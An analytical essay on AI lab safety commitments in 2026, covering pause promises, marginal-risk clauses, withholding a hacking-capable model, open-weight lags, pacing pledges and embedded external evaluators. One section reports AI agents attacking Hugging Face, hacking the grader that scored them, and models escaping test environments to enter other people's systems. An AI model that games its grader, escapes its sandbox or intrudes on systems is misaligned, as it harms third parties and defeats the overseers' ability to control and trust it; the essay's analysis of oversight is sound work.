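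On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, the delay was meant to secure the model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. No security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay if Anthropic's progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January, but he did not make the delay depend on what rivals did.

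A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's first filing that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic's policy no longer obliged it to pause and delaying put it at a disadvantage. If the new model arrives six weeks later as a result, a lab that was level with two rivals would lose about 4% of its expected payoff in Gan's model. But Anthropic announced the delay only after deciding on it, so no rival could have counted on it beforehand and been more careful as a result.

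### What a withdrawn promise costs

Critics argue that people had reason to expect Anthropic to stop if it had to. Anthropic presented the policy as a public commitment, and some of its staff defended it as a better alternative to the general pause in AI development that others were demanding. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. People who accepted that argument may have joined the company, or stopped pressing for stricter laws, because they expected it to keep that commitment.

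A promise to pause is also useful only when the company would rather not pause. Anthropic kept its promise while the safeguards were manageable and withdrew it when the next ones looked too hard. The existence of reckless competitors was no surprise, and on this view a reader of the 2023 policy could have predicted everything the company discovered in 2026.

Withdrawing a promise also makes a company's later promises less credible. Suppose rivals think there is an 80% chance that a company is reliable, meaning the kind that keeps costly promises. They also think a reliable company would withdraw a promise in circumstances like these 30% of the time, and an unreliable one 90% of the time. If the company withdraws its promise, rivals should lower their estimate from 80% to 57%. In the two-lab assurance game described earlier, a lab needs 75% confidence in its rival before taking care is worthwhile,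 so the company's next pledge would no longer be enough to reassure a rival.

Another criticism is that weakening the obligation to develop safeguards should lead to less work on them. Anthropic's own account of the old policy supports this. The company says the policy forced it to develop better safeguards, because staff knew they could not launch a model without them. Anthropic hopes that publishing ambitious goals and grading itself on them will have a similar effect. It might, but missing a public goal would embarrass the company without stopping a launch.

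However, the old promise could have left the field to less careful developers, and the earlier arithmetic gives reason to take that risk seriously. If rivals already assumed that Anthropic would find a way around its pause, the promise gave them little assurance, so Anthropic gave up little by admitting as much. Anthropic could also have escaped the promise more quietly by making the blank higher levels easy to satisfy and claiming that it had kept its word. It mentions this option and rejects it as contrary to the policy's intent.

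Unreliable companies may prefer to keep a promise on paper and reinterpret it, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with its cybersecurity safeguards. If so, openly withdrawing a promise is weaker evidence of bad faith than the 90% figure in the trust calculation implies, and might even count in a company's favour.

I find no good answer, though, to the objection that Anthropic had more than two options.

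A company can promise a short pause instead of an unlimited one or none at all. In Gan's model, a delay of about ten months left a lab almost no worse off and made everyone safer. Anthropic could have promised a fixed delay at each threshold, whatever its rivals did, and known in advance what it would give up. The 14-day waiting period is a small promise of this sort.

### When a rival has already released a dangerous model

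Under a marginal-risk clause, a company may relax its safeguards because a rival has released a comparable system without them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the most explicit such clause. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for those capabilities. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

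Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but did not specify which others or how it would decide. Meta's framework of the same month reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that could do only what others already could would not qualify.

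Anthropic's current policy also allows it to take rivals into account. If Anthropic thinks the industry's AI systems pose a high risk, and it goes ahead partly because its own systems add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to promote regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These rules make the argument more awkward to use, but they don't set a minimum level of safeguards.

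The reasoning behind such clauses is sound in some cases. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses AI to make a biological weapon. Then a company releases a capable open-weight model without safeguards, and the chance rises to 10%. A second company is about to release an equally capable model. Anyone who wants to misuse it can already use the first, so releasing the second without safeguards might raise the risk only to 10.5%, because a few people find the second model more convenient. Strict safeguards on the second model would then lower the risk by half a percentage point, but they would annoy thousands of honest biologists.

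But the second company's safeguards are nearly worthless only because the first company had none. If the first company later considers withdrawing its model or protecting the next one, it can argue that this would achieve almost nothing while the second company's unprotected model is available. Neither can reduce the risk alone, and each has a defensible reason not to try. The students in van Huyck's experiments were stuck in the same way.

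The argument also works only for harms where one unprotected model can substitute for another, which is not the case for accidents. Suppose every million users of a model add an independent 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, such as an AI agent with access to a power company's computers doing something its user never intended. A model with ten million users has a 9.6% chance of causing at least one such accident in a year. A second such model with ten million new users raises the total to 18.2%, so it adds almost as much risk as the first. It would add no risk if its users had switched from the first model. Similarly, a rival's carelessness does not make a company any less likely to lose control of an AI in its own laboratory. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers every category of danger that its framework tracks, including AI that improves itself.

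Small differences in ability can also matter. If a hundred people who want to build a weapon have enough training to do it with the first model's help, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If the second model is slightly better and gives clearer instructions for the difficult steps, a thousand people might be able to use it, and the chance rises to 63%. The two models could score almost the same on general tests. One company after another could also release a model slightly more capable than the last unprotected one, and each could truthfully claim to have added little.

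The company may also be wrong about its rival's safeguards. The rival's model may answer an alarming question in a test even though the rival watches for repeated questions, closes accounts and calls the police. In the weapons example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the first model is well protected in this way. If it is, removing the safeguards from the second would add 9 points of risk instead of half a point. The average increase is therefore about 3 points, six times what the company supposed.

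The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes this mistake. If four companies examine the same well-protected rival, and each independently has a 10% chance of concluding that it has no safeguards, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them relaxes its own. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that here one company's error gives the others a valid reason to relax their safeguards too, because a rival's model would then really be unprotected.

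There is also a tension in Anthropic's position. Its definition of a marginal-risk argument refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the whole company on the ground that its behaviour changes what rivals do, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, rivals would presumably also notice when Anthropic relaxed a safeguard, and relaxing it would add more risk than a calculation with fixed rivals suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company trying to lead by example draws its rivals into racing towards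 more powerful AI, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

### Raising safeguards with rivals, or lowering them

Under its second case, Anthropic raises its safeguards when its competitors have raised theirs, while under a marginal-risk clause a company lowers its safeguards when a competitor has none. With only two companies, both promises give a rival much the same incentive. In the prisoner's dilemma introduced at the start, company A gets 3 if both are careful, 1 if both are careless, 4 if only B is careful and 0 if only A is. Here v is the chance that B recognises A's care, and d is the chance that B detects A's carelessness in time to respond. We assume that B never mistakes care for carelessness, or carelessness for care.

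| B's rule | A's payoff if careful | A's payoff if careless |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 3 | 4 |
| Careless until it sees that A is careful | 3v | 1 |
| Careful until it sees that A is careless | 3 | 4 − 3d |

If B is always careful, A does better by being careless. Under either conditional rule, A does better by being careful as long as B's chance of seeing the truth is above one third. The two rules lead to different results when that chance is low. If v and d are both 20%, A will be careless under both rules. B will then be careless too if it was waiting for proof of A's care, but it has an 80% chance of staying careful if it was waiting for proof of A's carelessness. On this measure the lowering rule is safer, because B starts out careful and needs evidence to stop.

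That advantage shrinks as the number of companies grows. If four competitors each have an 80% chance of being demonstrably safe, there is a 41% chance that Anthropic's second case applies and a 59% chance that at least one competitor is not demonstrably safe. In that case, a company that treats missing proof as proof of weak safeguards can invoke a marginal-risk clause more often than not. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is therefore one of the most valuable parts of its clause.

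The competitors' incentives also differ. A company that drops its safeguards can trigger a marginal-risk clause alone, but one that improves them can bring Anthropic's second case into effect only if all the others have improved theirs or do so later, so it gets little in return for moving early. The threat that others will follow might deter a direct competitor from dropping its safeguards if it hoped to win customers with a less restricted product, because it would lose that advantage. A developer that gives its model away, or thinks safeguards are a nuisance, has no such advantage to lose and may be pleased. A third company that has kept its safeguards then faces two unrestricted competitors instead of one, so the punishment falls partly on a company that did nothing wrong.

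OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to limits how far it can lower its safeguards. Two companies that both keep this promise can't take turns undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a single company without such a promise can still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level, which may not be much protection if that company has none.

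Anthropic's third case avoids several of these problems. It applies if even one competitor has a better safeguard, and Anthropic doesn't need evidence about anybody else. A company that invents a cheap and effective filter can expect Anthropic to try to copy it, so the company has less reason to worry that its caution will put it at a disadvantage. However, the case covers only safeguards that would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, and Anthropic does not promise to hold back a model while it catches up.

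## Withholding a dangerous AI model while rivals catch up

The first lab to build a dangerous model can keep it from the public. Unlike a marginal-risk clause, which applies once a rival has released a dangerous model, withholding happens while the lab is still ahead. It protects people only until somebody else releases an equally capable model without good safeguards. How much that delay helps depends on how defenders use it.

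### What a head start is worth

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Once attackers have such a model, every open flaw does the same expected damage each month. Once defenders have it, they fix a share *a* of the remaining flaws each month. If defenders get the model L months before attackers do, only (1 − a)^L of the flaws are left when the attacks begin. Compared with giving it to everyone on the same day, the head start therefore prevents this share of the damage:

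1 − (1 − a)^L

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | 3-month lag | 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% |

The top row describes a lab that withholds its model and gives defenders no other help. All 1,000 flaws are still open when the rival catches up, so the lab has only postponed the damage. Defenders who fix a fifth of the flaws each month gain more from a three-month lag than slow defenders gain from a six-month lag.

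With several rivals, the head start lasts only until the first of them releases an equally capable model without safeguards. If four rivals each have an independent 30% chance of doing so within six months, there is only a 24% chance that the head start lasts that long.

The example also assumes that defenders can reduce the danger in a few months. That is reasonable for software flaws, which companies can fix in weeks, but may not be for a new biological virus.

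### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected others to have similar models before long, possibly including developers who would not deploy them safely.

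Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use. Choosing defenders this way was sensible, because a company that fixes a flaw in an operating system protects everyone who installs the update.

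In a May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, was a harder case. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and estimated, from the findings checked so far, that it had found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. By 22 May it had reported 530 to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more fixes soon. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Finding flaws had become easy, so the value of the head start was now limited by people's capacity to check and repair them.

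The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but the secrecy makes its results hard to check. After five months, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claim of 421 fixed findings with its public ledger, which listed 82 standard identifiers for software flaws. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a notice, so the real number of fixed flaws could be well above 82.

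Even a finished fix doesn't protect people until they install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model used fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users to work out how to attack Firefox. Defenders therefore need to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and shipping it, or the fix may help attackers first.

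Most defenders were outside the programme. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Each addition spreads the benefit but is also another place from which access could leak.

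### How soon others had something similar

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second, harder simulation that no model had solved before. These results contradict Schneier's claim that Mythos Preview had no advantage, but they also show that one rival was close behind.

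OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards instead of following Anthropic's example. The developer of a closed model like this keeps some control, since it can watch for misuse and ban accounts. But Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos.

Anthropic's complete restriction lasted about two months. On 2 June it said it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed for a general release. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The Fable models block or limit answers in dangerous areas, but vetted organisations can apply for the unrestricted versions.

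The first comparable open-weight model took longer. In October, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity index kept by the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, and warns that some scores rest on only a few tests. Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed attackers by a few weeks if they could get round OpenAI's safeguards, and by about half a year if they had to wait for a model they could run themselves.

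Whether attackers would have done much with an earlier release is disputed. Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, citing how little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A few weeks later, after a wave of serious flaws in widely used software nicknamed Black October, Lambert largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted to being nervous about it.

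GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April, because defenders had months to prepare before it appeared. If attackers did little damage with it, the danger may always have been small, or the head start may have given defenders enough time to prepare.

### The withdrawals of June 2026

On 12 June the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon apparently prompted the decision by reporting a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because the government had not used a formal test or an agreed threshold. The models came back on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to a set of American organisations.

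OpenAI then restricted its newest models too, but under government pressure. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Two leading American companies were then holding back their newest models at the same time, though neither was responding to the other.

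That same month, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and another Chinese lab, Moonshot, was preparing to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Stratfor warned that the American restrictions could hand Chinese companies a victory, which would be a case of displacement. On the day OpenAI confirmed its limits, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already closed the gap.

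That was an overstatement. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it four to seven months behind, and defenders can still do a lot in four months.

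The June order wasted some of that time because it also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted organisations that had it. In April, Anthropic had kept its model from attackers while defenders used it. By the reasoning in the table, withholding a model from everyone for nineteen days only postpones the damage. The order may have been more useful for giving Anthropic time to fix the weakness Amazon had found. If Anthropic used the time that way, the fix would outlast the withdrawal.

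The government has since made such reviews more regular, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls its framework "voluntary" in name only. But the framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It can therefore hold back the leading companies without slowing the open-weight developers whose progress determines how long the lead lasts.

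### Why one lag is three months and another is six

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the lag in hacking was about twice as long in October.

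Some of the difference comes from timing. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Lee and Barry measured the lag before that release, when GLM-5.3 had been available for at least a month.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not.

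But open-weight models also seem to be weaker at hacking than at other things. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's general index, so its four-month figure is a fairer comparison than Raschka's with Epoch's figure of six to seven months for hacking. Epoch took the two measurements several months apart, though, and the lag may have changed in between.

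Copying might explain part of this weakness. The Decoder connects Kimi K3's poor hacking results with an accusation by the American science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a technique called distillation. Fable's safeguards block many answers about hacking, so a model trained on its outputs would presumably learn more about ordinary programming than about attacks. If the accusation is true, withholding a model also slows rivals by preventing them from training on its answers, a benefit the table leaves out.

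A lab deciding whether to withhold a hacking model should use the lag measured for hacking, but shouldn't count on having all of that time. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released during most of 2025 and four to seven months for GLM-5.2, so the gap has clearly narrowed. These figures all count from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the model for some time before that, so a lab that starts helping defenders as soon as it recognises the danger can gain extra weeks.

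### Moonshot removes hacking material from training

As a precaution before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training but kept the general programming material. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks and a version trained without this precaution solved 90.5%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the precaution removed about a sixth of the improvement and left the new model far better at hacking than the old one.

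Attackers can choose among all the open-weight models, so they care about the best one available. According to Moonshot, V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's precaution kept the highest open-weight score in this comparison from rising from 85.7% to 90.5%. By this measure, about half of the 9.5-point cut made a difference, and the rest only put Kimi further below a model that attackers could already download.

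Even that half may not last. Removing material from training is probably harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, but someone who wants the missing skill can still train the model further. Doing this to a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters takes money and expertise, so a state could probably manage it but a petty criminal probably could not.

But only one group has to retrain the model and publish the result. If 200 groups can do this, and each has an independent 1% chance of publishing a version with its hacking skills restored, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. Moonshot could not recall that version or its own.

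The precaution seems to have left Moonshot's model competitive at programming. On a test of programming agents, Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If DeepSeek and Z.ai can make similar cuts with as little effect on performance, the precaution is worth copying. Moonshot's motives are unclear because China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier.

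AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's stated aim as "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever a competitor builds a better hacking model. If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could stay within that limit and still release a model as good at hacking as one another lab was withholding.

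## The September 2026 pledges to slow AI development

A lab that withholds one model can still start training the next. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI went further and publicly agreed, on the same day, that the industry should develop AI more slowly. By December Anthropic had outside evaluators working inside the company and had delayed a training run, and OpenAI had signed up its own evaluators, but the companies still had no common limit on how fast they could develop AI.

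### A summer of runaway agents

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Anthropic reported four similar accidents, in which its models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without permission, and Meta disclosed one.

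Outside testers had little chance of preventing the attack on Hugging Face. Companies usually showed them a finished model shortly before release, but the agents that carried out the attack came from a much earlier stage of development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic's old promise to pause, replied that many researchers at both companies did believe AI could wipe out humanity. He put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%.

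That same week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. He said it might do so together with other labs, but that it was unclear whether they would all agree. Anonymous sources gave this account to Bloomberg, and Oreskovic (2026) repeats it in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. On 11 September Altman told *Fortune* that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, and hinted that the companies would soon announce a joint plan.

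Amodei published his essay the next day. He gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors.

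### What Anthropic promised and what it asked of others

Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei asked governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors.

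The second step was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the possible agreements in Amodei's order of difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

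Anthropic's unilateral pledge covered verification and left speed to agreements that did not yet exist. Amodei wrote that pacing meant companies would take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm this, rather than that companies would halt training. He did not say how much time was adequate. An evaluator based at Anthropic could check whether the company had run a test it had promised, but not whether it was going too fast, because in September Anthropic had not committed to any particular speed.

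There is still a good argument for starting with the evaluators. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that cheating must be detected quickly, companies would probably break a speed limit they agreed on before they could verify compliance. But evaluators need access at every company in the agreement, and news of cheating has to get out while rivals can still respond.

### What the rivals said

Altman replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too, according to a single line in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post hostile to Anthropic.

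Only Altman promised anything in his reply, and he promised only to match the access for evaluators. Aumann's objection applies to the other replies, because a company that meant to keep racing would have been just as willing to write "Dario is right".

Amodei's motives drew similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A rule that delays all the companies equally preserves the leader's lead, so the leader has less to lose from it than anyone else. That is a reason for someone other than the leader to write the rule, but it doesn't make the rule a bad one. In Gan's model, the labs can all accept a limit that leaves their odds of winning unchanged.

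On 14 September Altman added that older policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's own framework, had mostly dealt with releasing finished models and did not cover development. OpenAI was now writing "explicit safety cases" before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. How much this slows OpenAI depends on whether a weak safety case would stop a training run, and on who decides that it is weak.

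### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use that day in place of "artificial intelligence".) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

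- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are supposed to stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
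- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This design is more serious than that of the 2023 White House commitments, which did not assign anyone to check compliance. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no deadline or penalty and, as Gan noted, no limit on speed.

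The accord is also weaker than what Amodei had promised. He had offered evaluators roughly the access of an employee, but a company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who visits for a week and reads what the company provides. The accord resembles the lowest proposal in the institution that Caparrós and colleagues study, except that members remain free to do more.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. On this view, the accord makes the people who understand the systems best and can change them fastest responsible for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described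 the terms less favorably: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Others treated the accord as a beginning, and its text gives them some support, since it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was already considering this. In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace the frontier more generally, though he would not have needed to ask for these last two measures if the accord had been enough.

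The record of the 2023 and 2024 commitments, whose clearest benefit was their influence on legislation, favours the second view.

### What had changed by December

Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. Accenture earns money by helping other businesses use AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating.

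METR's work at Anthropic is a better test of the pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a six-person METR team had begun work with employee-like access, Anthropic laptops and office space. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

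The new terms were a real improvement on the old ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the old terms, under which the three wrote that review for METR. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it did neither. Under the new terms, Anthropic gave up its veto but can still demand cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) explains that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

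Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had cut most of the best evidence from it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced, though the work may have begun under earlier terms. Outsiders can't tell how narrow the categories are in practice until METR has published a few more reports.

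Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' power, because bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish its findings.

OpenAI took two months to act on Altman's promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks they were good choices but that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised. The difference is clearest when Apollo's terms are set beside METR's at Anthropic:

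| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to the September pledge | Four months |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records and staff |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developers and would be noticed |
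| Cuts to reports | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What employees say | Staff are encouraged to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The last row matters a good deal because employees often know that a test was rushed or that a manager ignored a warning, and there may be no document to prove it. If OpenAI declines to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can tell the public that OpenAI declined, but not what the employee said.

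METR's role at OpenAI is also narrower than its role at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. He also says that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

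OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. By the accord's standard, it had plausibly kept its word. A weak common promise has the drawback that a company that has made a stronger promise alone can later point to the weaker one that everybody signed. That drawback did not exist on 12 September. OpenAI did call the agreements a first phase, so it may still close the gap between them and Altman's pledge.

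Anthropic's example probably changed how much access OpenAI felt obliged to offer evaluators more than whether it offered any. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman promised in the same words to let evaluators in, which is strong evidence of direct influence. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to do so, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and METR had already helped investigate the attack.

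The other four signatories seem not to have named embedded evaluators by early December. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spoken at the signing about several layers of audits and the need for public confidence, but Musk, who also signed, had still said only three words in support.

The clearest slowdown was Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before training its next model. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, so its rivals had barely had time to respond by early December. OpenAI's safety cases may also have delayed some training runs, but the company has not said so. It did say that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which may spare it some pressure from investors.

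Companies kept releasing new models in the meantime. By mid-November Epoch AI was testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Anthropic had also released Claude Mythos 5.2 by then. In China, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, which Bloomberg described in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

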